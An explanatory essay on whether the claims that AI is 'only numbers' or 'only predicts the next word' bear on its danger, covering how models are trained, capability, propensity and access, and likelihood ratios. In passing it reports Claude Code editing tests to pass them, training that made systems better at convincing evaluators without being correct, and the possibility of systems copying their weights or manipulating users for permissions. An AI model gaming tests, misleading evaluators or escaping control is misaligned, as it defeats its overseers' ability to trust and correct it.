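# Mechanistic and behavioural explanations of AI systems: what "it's just numbers" tells us about risk

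## How an AI model works and two ways to explain what it does

A mechanistic explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes its parts, what they do and how they fit together. A behavioural explanation describes which outputs follow from which inputs, without referring to parts. Both come up constantly in disputes about whether AI is dangerous. Some people dismiss the danger because a model is only numbers, or only predicts the next word, or only sits in a server room. A common reply is that only a system's behaviour matters, not what it is made of. To judge either side, a reader needs to know roughly how these systems work and what a risk consists of.

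### From input to output

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Everything after that is arithmetic on those lists. The arithmetic is governed by numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two "neurons", small processing units named after brain cells.

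Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, which in this case are weights. To multiply a list by a matrix, the computer takes each row of the grid, multiplies its entries one by one with the entries of the list, and adds up the products. For example, suppose the list is (2, 1) and the grid has the rows (3, −1) and (0, 2). The first row gives 3×2 + (−1)×1 = 5 and the second gives 0×2 + 2×1 = 2, so the output is (5, 2). Changing a weight changes the output. Real models do this with lists thousands of entries long, through dozens of successive layers.

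Between multiplications, the program applies a simple extra step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without such steps, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single multiplication by a different matrix. Most current models are "transformers", a design with a mechanism called attention, which uses the lists for other tokens in the text to update each token's list. How much each of the other lists contributes depends on the text.

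A last multiplication produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole pass again. This is called next-word prediction. A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand passes.

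### Where the weights come from

Nobody types the weights in. They start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the program feeds in a stretch of existing text and the model assigns probabilities to the token that comes next. The text itself supplies the right answer. The program then computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.24 means a loss of about 1.4, and 0.67 a loss of about 0.4. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves the weight a little that way:

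new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The developers choose η, a small number that sets the size of the step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

People write the training program, choose the data and fix the number and arrangement of the layers. They do not write the weights, and no line of the code specifies how to translate French or find a bug. Developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in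 the process favoured the rule the researchers intended.

Pre-training yields a base model, which is good at continuing text but rather awkward as an assistant. Developers then train it further, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers also use this stage to get models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The model still produces its output one token at a time, but its weights now reflect both what people tend to write and what scored well. An answer can score highly without being good. In another experiment from the same assessment, feedback on answers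 made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make them correct more often.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, which many engineers call scaffolding, is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The prompt lists the available tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, such as a web search or a computer command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. An agent is a model in such a loop. The same weights can be used in a chat window or in a program that holds a company's passwords.

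### Two kinds of explanation

In the philosophy of science, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. On this view, a mechanistic explanation describes how a phenomenon came about, stage by stage and without gaps. If the stages run A→B→C, the explanation must include how A produces B and how B produces C.

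Their main example is the nerve cell. A spreading electrical charge rotates part of a protein in the cell's membrane, a channel opens, sodium ions flow in and the cell's voltage rises. The explanation stops at the parts the field treats as basic, which for these biologists were molecules and ions, so it doesn't include quantum physics. Machamer and colleagues discussed only molecular biology and neurobiology and left open how far the idea extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists their definition among the three that philosophers now cite most, and notes that writers in this tradition mostly avoid strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

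An old household thermostat is simple enough to explain both ways. The behavioural explanation is that, with the dial at 20°C, the heating comes on below about 19°C and goes off above about 21°C. The mechanistic explanation is that the thermostat contains a strip of two metals joined together. The metals shrink at different rates as they cool, so the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact. Current then flows and turns on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and breaks the contact, which turns the boiler off.

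The behavioural explanation is enough to predict what the thermostat will do on an ordinary winter evening. It holds equally well for a digital thermostat, which has a sensor and a chip instead of a strip. But the two devices fail in different circumstances, which the on-off rule doesn't cover. A flat battery stops the digital one and dirt on the contact stops the old one, and only someone who knows the mechanism could have predicted either failure. A list of parts would not have been enough, because it leaves out the activities and organisation that the definition in Machamer and colleagues requires. Someone who knows only that the box contains a strip of brass and steel cannot tell whether it runs a heater or an air conditioner, since the same strip with the contact on its other side would do the opposite job.

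A complete behavioural description of a system would be its input-output function, which pairs every possible input with its output or, if the system is partly random, with the probability of each possible output. A thermostat's function is short enough to write on a card, but a language model's is too large for anyone to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs of just ten tokens, so any behavioural account of a model is based on a sample of its behaviour.

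### Several true descriptions of one machine

The best-known treatment of how such accounts relate is *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines. He argued that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

At the level of the task (Marr's term was "computational theory"), the register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. At the level of the algorithm, there is a way of writing numbers and a procedure for working on them, such as adding decimal digits from right to left, with carrying. A designer could choose binary, in which thirty-seven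 is 100101, and the totals would stay the same. At the physical level, there are gears, or wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register. Marr also mentions a working tic-tac-toe computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, describes a person who sorts index cards by hand.

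All of these descriptions can be true of one machine because they answer different questions. Marr compares them with two descriptions of gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature and pressure, and in principle they could also write an equation for every particle. The two accounts have to be consistent with each other. In the same way, a register can't be described as adding if its procedure drops the carry. Some facts need to be explained at a particular level. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two solid shapes, and few people would accept an explanation of this that didn't mention the drawing's two possible interpretations.

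For language models, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) puts matrix multiplication at the level of the algorithm and next-token prediction at the level of the task. It argues that the truth of either description has little or no bearing on whether a psychological description could also be true. But it concedes that some concepts depend on how a thing happens. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can rotate objects in their heads accurately. Psychologists conclude that these people do the task without imagery, rather than with imagery of another sort. So a fact about the lower levels can sometimes defeat a claim at a higher one, but someone has to show that it does so for the particular claim.

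Marr's scheme fits AI a little loosely. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and physical realisation, and that other researchers have divided the levels differently. Earlier work applied the levels to the learning process, with the learning algorithm in the middle, whereas *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies them to the trained model. An account of how a model learned does not necessarily explain what it now computes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* equates behavioural explanation with the task level. That is close, but the task level also includes why the device does what it does, which a record of inputs and outputs alone does not show.

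### Capability, propensity and access

Whether an AI system does harm depends on its capability, propensity and access, so a true description of the system, at any level, is not by itself an argument about risk. Capability is what the system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. Propensity is what it tends to do in the situations it encounters. Access is the users, tools, networks and machines through which its outputs reach the world.

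Capability and propensity call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. For capability they use a standard formula from the theory of testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Suppose a system has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, and a system will miss it if it is too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a band of tendencies where success is likely. In their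 tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's intrinsic capabilities and propensities from extrinsic factors, which are where people deploy it, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because the role of the intrinsic ones is still poorly understood. Access matters, for example, because a system that can use cloud computing has opportunities to copy its own weights elsewhere that a customer service chatbot lacks, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

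The three factors can affect one another. A better harness adds capability as well as access, so *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify a claim that a system is safe, asks for a large margin in any argument that a model is too weak to do damage. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that future systems could manipulate users into granting them more permissions, in which case greater capability would lead to greater access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that even a narrow capability can have serious consequences when it works through a powerful interface. The thermostat can only open and close a contact, which is harmless when it controls a boiler but might not be when it controls a reactor's cooling pump.

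An argument for safety must bear on at least one of the three. It can show that the system cannot do the harmful thing, that it will not do it in the circumstances it will meet, or that its outputs cannot reach anything they could damage. Propensity here includes the tendency to comply with harmful requests, since a model with no bad aims of its own can still help someone who has them. A true statement about a system gives no reason to worry less if it has no bearing on any of the three.

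### How far evidence should move an opinion

Few observations settle any of this outright, so it helps to have a measure of how much each one counts. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

E is the evidence and H is the claim. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by this ratio.

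Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the contact in her thermostat has stuck shut. The room is cold and the heating is on. The heating would be on whether the contact was stuck or working, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Her observation is accurate and concerns the right device, but it isn't evidence for either possibility. Then she warms the thermostat with a hairdryer and the heating stays on. If that is certain with a stuck contact and has a 5% chance with a working one, the ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

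The same calculation applies to a model that fails a hacking test. If the testers gave it no way to run commands, it would have failed with or without the skill, so the failure isn't evidence either way. Suppose instead that they gave it good tools and many attempts, and estimate that a model with the skill would still fail one time in ten, while a model without it would always fail. The ratio for the claim that the model has the skill is then 0.1, which lowers the probability of that claim from 50% to about 9%.

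## The argument that an AI is only numbers

Cynthia Rush, an associate professor of statistics at Columbia University, gave a short version of this argument at the *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, a panel discussion at the American Museum of Natural History in New York on 17 March 2026. She said that when someone asks ChatGPT a question, a mathematical equation turns the question into an answer, and "it's still math at the bottom". For that reason, she found it hard to see AI becoming very dangerous, at least in the short term.

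Others make the argument more firmly. The statistician William Briggs, in *Top 10 Reasons Not To Fear AI*, describes computers as collections of electronic switches that differ from an abacus only in degree, whereas human minds are "different in kind". He says there is zero chance that AI is an "existential" threat, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that anyone who looks "under the hood" of ChatGPT will understand that it isn't going to take over, and called it "just a statistical algorithm". Walid Saba writes in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* that a language model "only computes multiplication and weighted addition" and that such models "can never be harmful" on their own.

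As a set of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI system is only arithmetic.
2. Nothing that is only arithmetic can be dangerous.
3. So an AI system is not dangerous.

The argument is valid: if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. But none of these four people explicitly states the second premise, and at least two would reject it as worded. Briggs accepts that AI can pose a threat when bad people use it. Wooldridge told Evans that people will die because companies release products without proper safeguards, and gave the example of a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor and gets poor medical advice from a chatbot. By 2026 he was predicting a major AI disaster, and the possibilities in RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) include a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems.

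So the critics seem to mean, more narrowly, that arithmetic can't be dangerous on its own, or can't be dangerous to humanity as a whole. They still need some form of the second premise to connect the remark about numbers to danger.

### What "only arithmetic" covers

The first premise is true of the calculation. Nobody has to add a further ingredient to the arithmetic to get an answer.

A calculation on its own does nothing, though. An AI runs on a physical machine in a data centre, and the arithmetic describes what the machine's circuits do. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this its first objection. The machine's outputs appear on screens that people read, and they can also control robots.

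Briggs would reply that a computer is the same thing whether its clock ticks once a day or billions of times a second. Speed doesn't change the computer's output, but it does change the risk. Steel wool combines with oxygen both when it rusts and when it burns, and the two differ mostly in speed. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token. A clerk doing one operation a second with a pencil would need more than 6,000 years to do the same, which is far too slow to threaten an airline.

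The word "only" is also ambiguous. It can mean that arithmetic is enough to produce the output, which is true, or that no other description of the system is worth giving, which is false for the same reason that it was false of Marr's cash register. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "deepity" for a statement with two readings, one true but uninformative and the other profound but wrong or meaningless. The essay's narrator opens Tolstoy's novel, finds nothing but ink on paper and writes a furious review. "AI is just linear algebra" is ambiguous in the same way. The argument is persuasive because "only" changes meaning between its premises. The first premise is true on the weaker reading, while the second is tempting only on the stronger one.

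### Whether arithmetic can do harm

Ransomware refutes the second premise in its general form. It is malicious software that uses arithmetic to scramble a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Suppose a hospital record consists of the numbers 8, 5 and 12. The program adds the secret numbers 40, 17 and 63 and replaces the originals with 48, 22 and 75. Anyone who has the secret numbers can subtract them to recover the record, but the hospital doesn't have them. Real ransomware uses much harder arithmetic, but it does nothing else to the numbers in the file.

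A defender can reply that the danger there comes from the criminals. This is the first of the narrower versions, which holds that arithmetic does only the harm that someone intends. But an infusion pump that gets a decimal point wrong can kill a patient by accident. Training can also produce unintended results, because nobody writes the weights. In the AMNH debate, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which will try to edit the tests its program has to pass so that they are easier. The harm is slight, but no one asked for it, and the model is as much arithmetic as any other.

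The second narrower version says that arithmetic cannot endanger humanity as a whole. No past case could refute this, since nothing has yet wiped out humanity, so it needs a supporting argument, which Saba offers. He excludes hurricanes, as well as rocks and knives that people misuse. To be dangerous in his sense, an entity must choose a harmful goal and devise a plan with several subgoals. Before moving on from the first subgoal, the entity must know that it has achieved it, which requires knowing what is now true. Saba says language models cannot carry out such a plan because they cannot tell truth from falsehood.

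This argument is better than the appeal to arithmetic alone because it depends on models lacking a specific ability that serious harm might require. But the fact that models multiply and add contributes very little to it. A digital thermostat compares two numbers and turns off the boiler when the room is warm enough, so it registers that the job is done, yet it has no beliefs. An agent in a harness receives the result of each command as text, and an error message makes a different next command likely. People can test whether a particular model tracks its progress well enough to complete a long plan. Saba's definition also excludes much of what people worry about, since a system could do enormous damage without contemplating anything.

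The most popular reply is an analogy with biology. A tiger is only biochemistry, but that is no reason to feel safe near one. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* makes this point with a joke picture. A member of the AMNH panel said that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill anyone, but "that doesn't mean that tigers are fake."

The tiger is a slightly weaker refutation than ransomware. Briggs denies that living things are machines, so he could refuse to accept that a tiger is only biochemistry, whereas nobody denies that ransomware is arithmetic. The comparison also has a limit that its users don't always mention, which is that the danger of tigers doesn't show that other things made of biochemistry, such as house cats, are dangerous. The If Anyone Builds It site points out that human brains run on chemistry and got people to the moon, and that AI systems already write poetry and drive cars.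 It then asks why consisting of maths should stop them from doing more complex things tomorrow. That is a good question for someone who claims that it must stop them, but it isn't evidence that they will do those things.

### From parts to whole

Part of the second premise's appeal comes from the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have a property because each of its parts has it. A single multiplication can't hurt anyone, but it doesn't follow that a trillion of them are harmless. The If Anyone Builds It page gives two examples of wholes that differ from their parts. Ones and zeros can encode a photograph of flowers, which doesn't have to be about numbers. A brain works with chemicals such as norepinephrine, but a person can think about subjects other than chemistry.

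Reasoning from parts to whole is sometimes valid. If every tile on a floor is red, the floor is red, and ten 5 kg boxes make a 50 kg pile. These inferences work because a rule connects the property of the parts to the property of the whole, however the parts are arranged. Harmlessness has no such rule, since charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre can each be stored safely in a jar, but grinding them together in the right proportions makes gunpowder.

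Computing has sound examples too. If no step in a program involves chance, the program doesn't either. If none of the instructions available to a program can change or delete a file, no combination of them can. The second example could reassure someone because it concerns access. "It only does arithmetic" sounds similar but rules out nothing, since changing a file is also an operation on numbers.

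Matrix multiplication provides a third. A network that did nothing else would be linear however many layers it had, and linear networks cannot compute, for example, "exclusive or" (XOR), a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise gives 0. Kang writes in *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of university lecture slides, that "Linear models always fail for XOR!"

The proof takes a few lines. A linear model with two inputs, even with a constant added, has the form

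y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

No linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b can compute exclusive-or. For inputs (0, 0) the output must be 0, so b = 0. For (1, 0) it must be 1, so w₁ = 1. For (0, 1) it must be 1, so w₂ = 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2, when the rule requires 0. In this case, knowing that the parts are linear is enough to show what the whole can't do. The proof doesn't apply to actual language models, because they also contain non-linear steps, which makes "just linear algebra" literally false of them.

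### Two networks that differ in one number

One simple non-linear step, which replaces a negative number with zero, is enough to get past this limit. Take a network with two intermediate values:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂. A second network is identical except that the 2 is a 1, so its output is h₁ − h₂. Both networks have only four possible inputs, so a small table can show their complete behaviour.

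| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first network computes "exclusive or". The second computes ordinary "or", which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

Suppose an electrician connects two smoke detectors to a network's inputs, where 1 means smoke, and a siren to its output. With the second network, the siren sounds when either or both detectors pick up smoke. With the first, it sounds when exactly one does, so a small kitchen fire would wake the household, but the siren would stop if the fire spread to the detector on the stairs. Both networks are only numbers, with the same layout and operations, and someone who knew only that could not say which one to install.

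The two differ in their weights, and anyone who reads the weights and works through the table will find the fault. So the numbers matter a great deal, but "only numbers" leaves out which numbers they are and how they fit together, just as "brass and steel" leaves out how a thermostat is put together.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a closely related mistake, the "Redescription Fallacy", in which critics conclude that a model can't capture some mental ability because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. According to the paper, what matters is whether such operations can carry out the relevant process when suitably organised. Its subject is human cognition, but the point about organisation also applies to smoke alarms. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds that a mechanism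 common to all language models cannot explain why three of them behave differently after different training.

### How much the fact counts as evidence

The fact that an AI is only numbers should not change anyone's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous, even slightly. Dangerous and harmless models are both certain to be only numbers, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the equivalent point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A model's use of matrix multiplication is consistent with both superficial pattern matching and a general capability of this kind, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

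The ratio is 1 because the comparison is between two models. The same fact can be strong evidence when the alternative is something other than a model. For example, someone who suspects that a spirit or a person in another room is answering his questions learns a lot when he finds out that the answers come from a computer program.

A more reasonable argument starts from experience. Nearly all the programs and equations that people have ever used, including calculators, spreadsheets and weather forecasts, could not attack anybody. It is reasonable to presume that a new one can't either, as long as nothing else is known about it. But a little specific evidence can outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose that one program in 10,000 can break into a company's network, and that such programs pass a certain test nine times in ten, while other programs pass it once in a million. A pass has a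 likelihood ratio of 900,000, so it raises the odds that a program can break in from 1:9,999 to about 90:1, a probability of nearly 99%.

### Better versions of the argument

People who say that AI is only numbers may mean something more defensible, such as that there is no magic in it. When the moderator of the AMNH debate, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked whether there was "evil math", Rush answered that it didn't feel like evil. Soares agreed with her and said that the danger he feared came from indifference. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* also says that nothing about the step from simple parts to complicated behaviour is ineffable or magical. Since both sides accept this point, it can't settle their disagreement. It is a fair answer to anyone who expects hatred of humanity to appear in a computer from nowhere. But it would count against the risk only if serious harm required something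 beyond physical mechanism, and ransomware and floods cause serious harm through physical mechanisms alone. Wooldridge's remark that there is no "mind" on the other side of the screen raises questions about consciousness and understanding, which are separate from what the outputs can do.

The argument may also mean that we know how an AI works. Rush said at the debate that "we already know exactly what's happening", because there is an equation, even if writing it out would take a stack of paper a mile high. At 500 numbers to a sheet, that stack would hold about 8 billion weights, the size of a fairly small model. She added that people find it hard to interpret the equation in terms that make sense to them.

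That last admission matters more than the equation, because someone can know every operation in a model and still be unable to say what it will do with a request it has never processed. Similarly, the complete rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. When an engineer says she knows how a bridge works, we feel safer because she can calculate the load at which it would fail. Knowing how an AI works would be reassuring in the same way if it let us predict the harmful outputs or prove that there aren't any. We can do that for the smoke-alarm network, but not yet for large models. Wooldridge, who told Evans to look under the hood, said in the same interview that researchers don't understand exactly why these tools go wrong or what their capabilities are. The announcement of his Royal Society *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) describes researchers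 as inventing a new field of "experimental AI" to understand them. They would have less need of experiments if they could work out the answers from the equation. In the lecture itself, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he contrasted language models with systems that compute precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems.

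Rush also made a more specific claim, that a bigger network will not acquire long-term goals by itself and would need "outside scaffolding" to pursue them. This claim is relevant to risk because it concerns what a model tends to do and what it has the means to do. It may well be right about a bare model that only returns text, but people build the scaffolding. When she spoke, people were already using programming agents, and one of her fellow panelists described Claude Code as a competent research assistant. If goals come from the combination of a model and its scaffolding, then assessments need to cover the combination, and Rush's claim is reassuring only where nobody has built the scaffolding.

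Briggs's claim that minds and computers differ in kind would be the hardest to establish. He argues that a computer's states are discrete whereas minds work in a continuous space, and that some human thought isn't material. Many philosophers would dispute both claims. Even if they are correct, he would still have to show that large-scale harm depends on something minds have and switches lack. A hydrogen bomb can cause such harm without an intellect. It does need people to launch it, and he would presumably say the same of AI, but his concession about bad people gives no reason to think the damage they could do would be limited.

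Briggs does try to supply the missing step. He argues that computer models can only copy and follow pre-set rules, so they cannot produce new ideas, and mathematicians' jobs are safe. But people choose only the rules for multiplying, not the weights, and most of what a model does depends on the weights. A speaker on the AMNH panel also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had produced some novel contributions to physics. Briggs could answer that these aren't new ideas because a new idea requires an intellect, but then his claim would only be about what to call the output. If a model designs a weapon that nobody had thought of before, it makes little practical difference whether the design counts as an idea.

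### Inferring danger from inscrutable matrices

A model can be harmless even if nobody understands how it works. A large network that identifies birds from their songs is a mass of numbers that nobody can read, and it threatens no one. Some people argue that a large model must be dangerous because nobody can read its billions of weights and say what they do. This has the same flaw as the argument it opposes. If harmless and dangerous models are about equally hard to understand, the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

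Inscrutability is a fact about what people currently know. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* acknowledges that the knowledge of how these systems work may well exist to be found, but that we don't have it yet. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model is dangerous, and that fully understanding its weights would settle whether it is. She should then expect a 30% chance that studying the weights would show the model to be dangerous and a 70% chance that it would show it to be harmless. Until someone does that work, she has no reason to raise or lower her estimate.

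Ignorance can still be a good reason for caution. A walker who finds a mushroom she can't identify has no evidence that it is poisonous, but she would be foolish to eat it, because the meal isn't worth much to her and a mistake could kill her. Her decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Soares made a similar comparison at the AMNH debate, imagining a nuclear power plant whose engineers, when asked about safety, reply that one team is trying to find out what is going on inside and another is measuring whether it is currently exploding. These engineers have no good grounds for saying that the plant won't melt down, which is a serious problem if they want to switch it on, even though their answer doesn't show that it will.

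His case against building superintelligence, AI that outdoes the best humans at every mental task, rests only partly on inscrutability. He also claims that training gives models unintended drives, with the edited tests as an early example, and that companies are trying to make the same kind of system far more capable. Evidence about what models do can support or undermine those two claims, because they concern propensity and capability.

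## The argument that an AI only predicts the next word, and the real limits of design

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the phrase "stochastic parrots" became popular with critics of language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches words together "without any reference to meaning". It warned about the environmental harm from training, the biases in text from the internet, and readers who mistake fluency for comprehension. According to Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, the description was reasonable for the models of that time, such as BERT and GPT-2. People still apply it to much more capable systems, often to argue that there is little to fear.

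Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used a similar description at the AMNH debate in 2026. When Tyson asked why he was so calm, Schmidt answered that the technology is "doing next-word prediction across a very large number of words". He said that these systems are not intelligent and don't set their own objectives: "We say what it wants." (The museum's transcript prints some of Soares's remarks under Schmidt's name, including the story about edited tests, but these words are a reply to Soares.) In Schmidt's view, people who fear an AI with its own aims are assuming discoveries that nobody has made yet. But he also said that next-word prediction had given us "enormous power", and that humanity would have to decide what to allow once systems begin to improve themselves.

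People who go further than Schmidt and dismiss the danger altogether need something like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. A system that only predicts the next word cannot do something that serious harm requires, such as planning or pursuing a goal.
3. So a language model cannot do serious harm.

This argument is better than the one about numbers. All software consists of numbers, including ransomware, but only one kind of machine predicts words, and a specific kind of machine can have real limits. For example, a linear network can't compute "exclusive or". A proof of a comparable limit for next-word prediction would apply to every language model. But most people who use the argument don't offer a proof, or any other support for the second premise.

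### What "predicts the next word" describes

The phrase may refer to the form of a model's output, to its training or to what goes on inside it.

As a description of the output, it is true and rules out almost nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

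This holds for any source of text. If a brilliant chemist would write certain reports with certain probabilities, there is a set of next-word probabilities that would produce the same reports just as often. So producing one word at a time doesn't restrict which texts a system can produce.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out that it is often false to say that developers train a model only to predict the next token, because reinforcement learning follows pre-training. They add that pre-training still took up the vast majority of the data and computing power.

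Even in pre-training, predicting the next word involves many different tasks, because the text covers every subject, and some of those tasks require reasoning. Suppose the training text contains "4,317 × 286 = 1,234,662". Most multiplications of this size appear nowhere else in the text, so a model can't rely on having seen the answer. If it gives each of the ten digits an equal chance at every position, its loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, per digit, and about 16 for all seven. A model that does the multiplication correctly can get the loss close to zero. *Deflating Deflationism* makes the same point with "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", where predicting the next word takes a simple logical inference.

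Training rewards accurate next-word prediction, but that doesn't tell us what a particular model has learned. It might have memorised short sums without learning to carry. Memorisation can't explain everything a model does, though. Gilestro compares Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, with a training text of perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes, some 30 to 100 times as much. The model is too small to hold a copy of all that text, so it must have compressed it somehow. It can still have memorised particular passages and test questions, and compression doesn't require understanding, since zip software compresses text without understanding it.

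### A training task and what it produces

We can't tell what goes on inside a model from its training task alone, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting people for surviving and having children, but someone working on a maths problem uses steps such as carrying the one, without thinking about how the answer will help her reproduce. Similarly, next-token training shaped the mechanisms in a language model, but they may work in ways that don't resemble looking up which word usually comes next.

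His example is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a very pure case of next-token prediction. The model has to keep track of how far along the line it is. The researchers found that it represents positions on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating them. Nobody designed that method or could have guessed it from the words "next-token prediction".

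Hussain and colleagues make the evolutionary comparison by joking that humans are "just next-child producers". The comparison refutes the assumption that a simple objective can only produce a simple system, but it can't show that a simple objective will produce a sophisticated one. Evolution rewarded sea sponges for reproducing too, and they have no nerve cells. Hussain and colleagues accept that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of online text, and that competition for resources may have mattered. Alexander also allows that the algorithms in brains and AIs will differ, and that some of the differences could be important. He also makes the more ambitious claim that people are themselves predictors, of sensations rather than tokens. This claim relies on a theory of the brain called predictive coding, but the reply about evolution doesn't depend on that theory.

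### "Just a next-token predictor"

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the name "Justaism" for the doctrine that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and that fear of an AI takeover is therefore "justa" science-fiction fantasy. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it wouldn't change civilisation, "it'll only seem-to-change it!" He separates two questions that people often conflate: whether AI will outperform people, take over or threaten our existence, and whether it will ever truly think. Either answer to one is compatible with either answer to the other.

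For someone interested in risk, I think no other reply does as much work in so few words... 

It removes from the dispute a question that nobody knows how to settle. But a nickname doesn't refute anybody, and some people who say "just" mean that the system lacks a specific ability. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt these people, and don't object to research that finds particular deficits in language models or to worked-out arguments that a system can't learn what words mean from their form. Their paper doesn't argue that models think.

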